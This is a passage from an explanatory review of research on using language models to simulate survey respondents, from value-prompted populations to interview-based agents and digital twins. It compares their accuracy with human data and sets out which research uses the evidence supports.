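Yehudai and colleagues studied these links by asking seven open models more than five million questions. Their value prompt names one of Schwartz's ten values and adds his definition, which for power is "You value social status and prestige, and control or dominance over people and resources." Prompts with only the value's name produced the expected oppositions between values less consistently.

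Each model took the 40-item PVQ 100 times with every prompt. To compare the results with human data, the researchers calculated how strongly each value correlated with every other one across the simulated people. They then turned the correlations into a map on which values that go together are close, and shifted, rotated and resized it to fit the human map as well as possible. The score is:

$$S_V = 1 - d$$

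Here $d$ is the remaining mismatch, which ranges from 0 to 1. All seven models reproduced the circle, with average scores between 74 and 87 out of 100. Because the program searches for the best fit, even a random map would score above 0.

A simulated population also needs the right mix of people. According to the human research that Yehudai and colleagues used, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. The table shows five ways of mixing the prompted models. The third column gives the share of the population that would receive the security prompt if security were the dominant value of a hypothetical 8% of people.

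| Mix | People without a dominant value | Share with the security prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Not considered | 10% | 79.4 |
| Rescaled | Left out | 17% | 80.9 |
| Spread evenly | Divided equally among the ten values | 13.3% | 81.8 |
| Unprompted | Simulated by a model without a value prompt | 8% | 82.8 |
| Model-specific | Not considered; each value counts by how well its prompt reproduces the human pattern | Depends on the model | 78.8 |

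Using an unprompted model for 53% of the simulated population beat equal weights on all seven models and was the best mix on six, so the advantage is consistent, though small. But an unprompted model has the assistant's default character rather than a neutral one. That character tends to favour universalism and self-direction, and more than half of this population would share it. The score doesn't penalise this lack of variety because it measures only how values relate to one another.

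### Values and behaviour

The researchers then tested whether values predict behaviour in the models as they do in people. They correlated each value with each behaviour, in the models and in earlier human studies, and scored how closely the two sets of correlations matched, with 100 being a perfect match. The table gives averages over the seven models, using the mix with unprompted models.

| Test | What the model answers | Human comparison | Score |
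|---|---|---|---|
| Paired Charity Game | Whether to keep 15 shekels or give them to a partner, which also earns a charity 15 | 46 students | 77.7 |
| Everyday behaviour | How often it did each of 85 things in the past year | 1,857 people in four countries | 72.5 |
| BFI-2 | Personality items | 246 students | 64.4 |
| Donation causes | How likely it is to donate to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 donors | 45.2 |
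| Prosocialness | How often it helps, shares and comforts | 585 young adults | 39.1 |

Qwen3-235B had the best average, at 68.0. Llama 3 8B had the worst, at 45.8, and scored slightly below zero on prosocialness. Equal weights did a little better here than the mix with unprompted models (an average of 61.1 versus 59.8), so the best mix depends on what a researcher wants to measure.

Most of this "behaviour" consists of further questionnaire answers. A model hasn't done anything in the past year, so its report of everyday behaviour is a guess about what such a person would say. Only the charity game involves a choice, and the model has no money to lose. The game's high score is also based on only 46 students, and a correlation from so few people has a margin of error of about 0.3 either way. Self-reports often fail to predict what a model does in other tasks, so these results can't show that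 value prompts produce realistic behaviour.

The score also ignores how strong the correlations are. If every correlation were four times as large in the simulation as in people, for example 0.8 instead of 0.2, the score would still be 100. This exaggeration is likely because each simulated person is devoted to a single value, and the prompted part of the population is only ten characters repeated many times. IROTE's self-reflections could make it worse, since they can push a single value into every reply.

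Data on real people usually consists of questionnaire answers rather than labels like "greatly values power". Yehudai and colleagues therefore replaced the description with a Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) completed by a model that had been prompted to hold particular values. The average match with human data fell from 59.0 to 41.5. GPT-OSS-120B did slightly better with the completed questionnaire, while Qwen3-235B dropped to 16.8. Some models can evidently infer a person's values from their answers, but researchers can't assume that a strong model will.

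### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 real Americans in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. These people told their own life stories to an AI interviewer, whereas Anthology's backstories are invented. The interviewer followed an existing sociological protocol and asked its own follow-up questions. The interviews took about two hours and produced 6,491 words on average.

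The participants then completed the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes, along with the BFI, five economic games for real money and five psychology experiments. Two weeks later they did all of it again, except the interview. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the retest indicates how well any simulation could reasonably do. A common measure divides the simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency:

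$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{simulation's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with themselves}}$$

The 2024 version of the study used GPT-4o and became known for a relative accuracy of 85% on the GSS. A revision in November 2026 used Claude Opus 5.5. The model's prompt contained a person's information but not the answers it had to predict. The researchers also removed 27 GSS questions that overlapped with the interview. The table shows the model's accuracy on 150 questions.

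| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Paragraph written by the person | 59.7% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

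Always giving the most common answer already achieves a relative accuracy of 75%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds. Demographics add almost nothing to that baseline. Interviews and surveys do improve accuracy, and combining them closes about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy achieved with demographics and the person's own consistency.

Much of an interview is redundant for this purpose. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. The interviews contained the answer to about one GSS question in ten and evidence for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

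An ordinary statistical model matched the combined simulation, at 72.6%, but it had to learn from other participants' answers to the same question. A prompted model can attempt a question nobody has answered.

The interviews also improved predictions of personality. On the five-point scale, the average error fell from 0.65 with demographics to 0.47 with the interview and survey, compared with 0.30 for the participants' retest. But the richer information didn't help in the economic games, which are the study's best test of behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with all the information, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulated people stayed too close to the choices that earn the most money.

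Three of the researchers, including Park, later founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. The data collection and first analyses took place before the company was founded, but the 2026 revision came afterward.

### Digital twins and new questions

A digital twin is a model prompted with a lot of information about one real person. Peng and colleagues tested twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each twin's prompt contained the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The people and their twins then answered the questions in the new studies.

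| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, answers from the model | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Twins given 500 answers were no more accurate than twins given 14 demographic details. They ranked people somewhat better, but their correlation of 0.20 was still weak. The best correlation from any version, including twins based on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.23, with GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 0.

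The twins' answers also varied less than people's, with a smaller standard deviation on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of a model with no personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025) likewise found that twins' answers about trust in health care clustered around the middle of the scale.

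Some results suggest that models recognise famous experiments. People tend to stick with a preselected option. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one. They also answered factual questions almost perfectly, including ones that real participants got wrong. A simulation that reproduces well-known studies may therefore fail on the new studies researchers need it for.

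### Flattened groups

Surveys often compare groups, so errors about groups can matter more than errors about individuals. Park and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who warn that models used in place of human participants can "misportray and flatten identity groups". Flattening a group means making its members look more alike than they are.

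The overall spread of answers can hide this problem because it combines two kinds of difference:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{within groups}} + \sigma^2_{\text{between groups}}$$

Suppose two equally large parties average 3.4 and 2.6 on a five-point question, with a standard deviation of 1.0 within each. The overall variance is 1.0 + 0.16 = 1.16. In a simulation, the parties might average 4 and 2, with a standard deviation of only 0.3 within each. The overall variance would then be 0.09 + 1 = 1.09, which is almost correct even though nearly all the simulated respondents give their party's stereotypical answer.

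The Pew Research Center compared digital twins with its own polls and found that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially unreliable for Republicans and Black adults (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), a chapter of the same report, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

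Peng and colleagues found that their digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The twins also relied on stereotypes. Even when given hundreds of a person's own answers, they responded more like twins given only demographic details than like the real person.

Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes a test of a simulation called THESEUS. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the outcome. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. Its overall error was 6.6 points, but its error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. THESEUS pulled every group towards an even split, whereas Pew's twins exaggerated the differences between groups, so researchers can't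 correct simulated groups simply by shrinking the gaps between them.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced THESEUS's error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a real poll, a larger sample reduces the random error that comes from who happens to answer. That error is only about 2 points with 500 people, so most of the simulation's error must come from the model's inaccurate predictions of people's opinions.

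Elections test models on facts they could not have seen in training. In Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, simulated polls of 14 races had a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the parties, compared with 6.4 points for averages of real polls from the same day. Fourteen races are too few to measure the gap precisely, but the result gives no reason to replace real polls with simulated ones.

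### The proponents' replies

Some of these problems were already known. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, tested whether ChatGPT with personas could reproduce public opinion. Park and colleagues cite this study among the evidence that simulated answers vary too little and that simulated attitudes are too consistent with one another. They argue that many such errors come from prompts with little personal information. The table shows how far the interview and survey answers corrected them.

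| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, relative to participants | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to participants | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |

Richer information removed about half of each error or slightly more, but none disappeared.

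Park and colleagues also answer Peng and colleagues. A simulation given only demographics agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time. A simulation given the interview and survey agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the impersonal simulation 64%. The difference in accuracy between political groups also shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 percentage points, and 5.2 points is also the difference in how consistently those groups answered the retest.

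The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Park and colleagues predicted attitudes to politics, religion and family from a life interview and from other answers to the same survey, so the prompt was closely related to the questions. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations that often had little to do with the prompt. When Park and colleagues tested games with real money, which were further from the interviews, the extra information stopped helping there too. They also warn that an interview about fashion isn't worth paying for if the task is about exercise. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that richer personas fail to reproduce individuals.

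### Which uses the evidence supports

The most defensible use is simulating a study before recruiting people, because results from real participants can still correct the simulation's mistakes. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, the simulated effects were far too large, but their sizes correlated at 0.92 with the real ones. A researcher with ten possible messages for a health campaign could therefore use a simulation to pick a few to test on real people. Five experiments are limited evidence, although Park and colleagues also cite a 2026 *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which models predicted the results of social science experiments.

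Researchers shouldn't use the same simulation to decide how many participants to recruit. Detecting a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes roughly 390 people per group. If the simulation exaggerates the effect 4.9 times, the calculated sample size would be fewer than 20 per group, and a real study of that size would almost certainly miss the effect. Simulations can also produce spurious effects. One of the five experiments had no reliable effect in people, but the simulation with demographics produced a significant one, and the simulation with survey answers produced a significant one in the opposite direction.

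Simulations may also help fill in missing answers from people who have already said a lot about related subjects. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) describes a twin that saves participants time by answering questions for them, but only when its confidence is above 75%. Otherwise, it leaves the question to the person. The twin answered about half of the questions, with an average error of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.22 when it answered all of them.

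Value-prompted populations are useful for forming hypotheses about which values go with which attitudes. They can't show how strong those links are or how many people hold a view, because Yehudai and colleagues' scores don't test either.

The evidence doesn't support using simulations to predict what a particular person will do or to measure public opinion, particularly on new issues or in small groups. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also advises against using twins to study cognitive biases, change over time or differences between people without specific evidence that they work for that purpose. The Pew Research Center runs simulations only as experiments and doesn't report their results as public opinion. It expects that AI may eventually imitate people's answers better, but considers asking real people part of the point of polling.

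Researchers can catch some failures with a few simple checks before they commit to a simulation. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes checking whether the results stay similar after a minor model update, whether group differences fit what is already known, and whether the "average" opinion is a plausible mixture of the groups' opinions. For instance, if 70% of simulated Democrats and 30% of simulated Republicans support a policy, support among a simulated public made up of those two groups can't be 80%.
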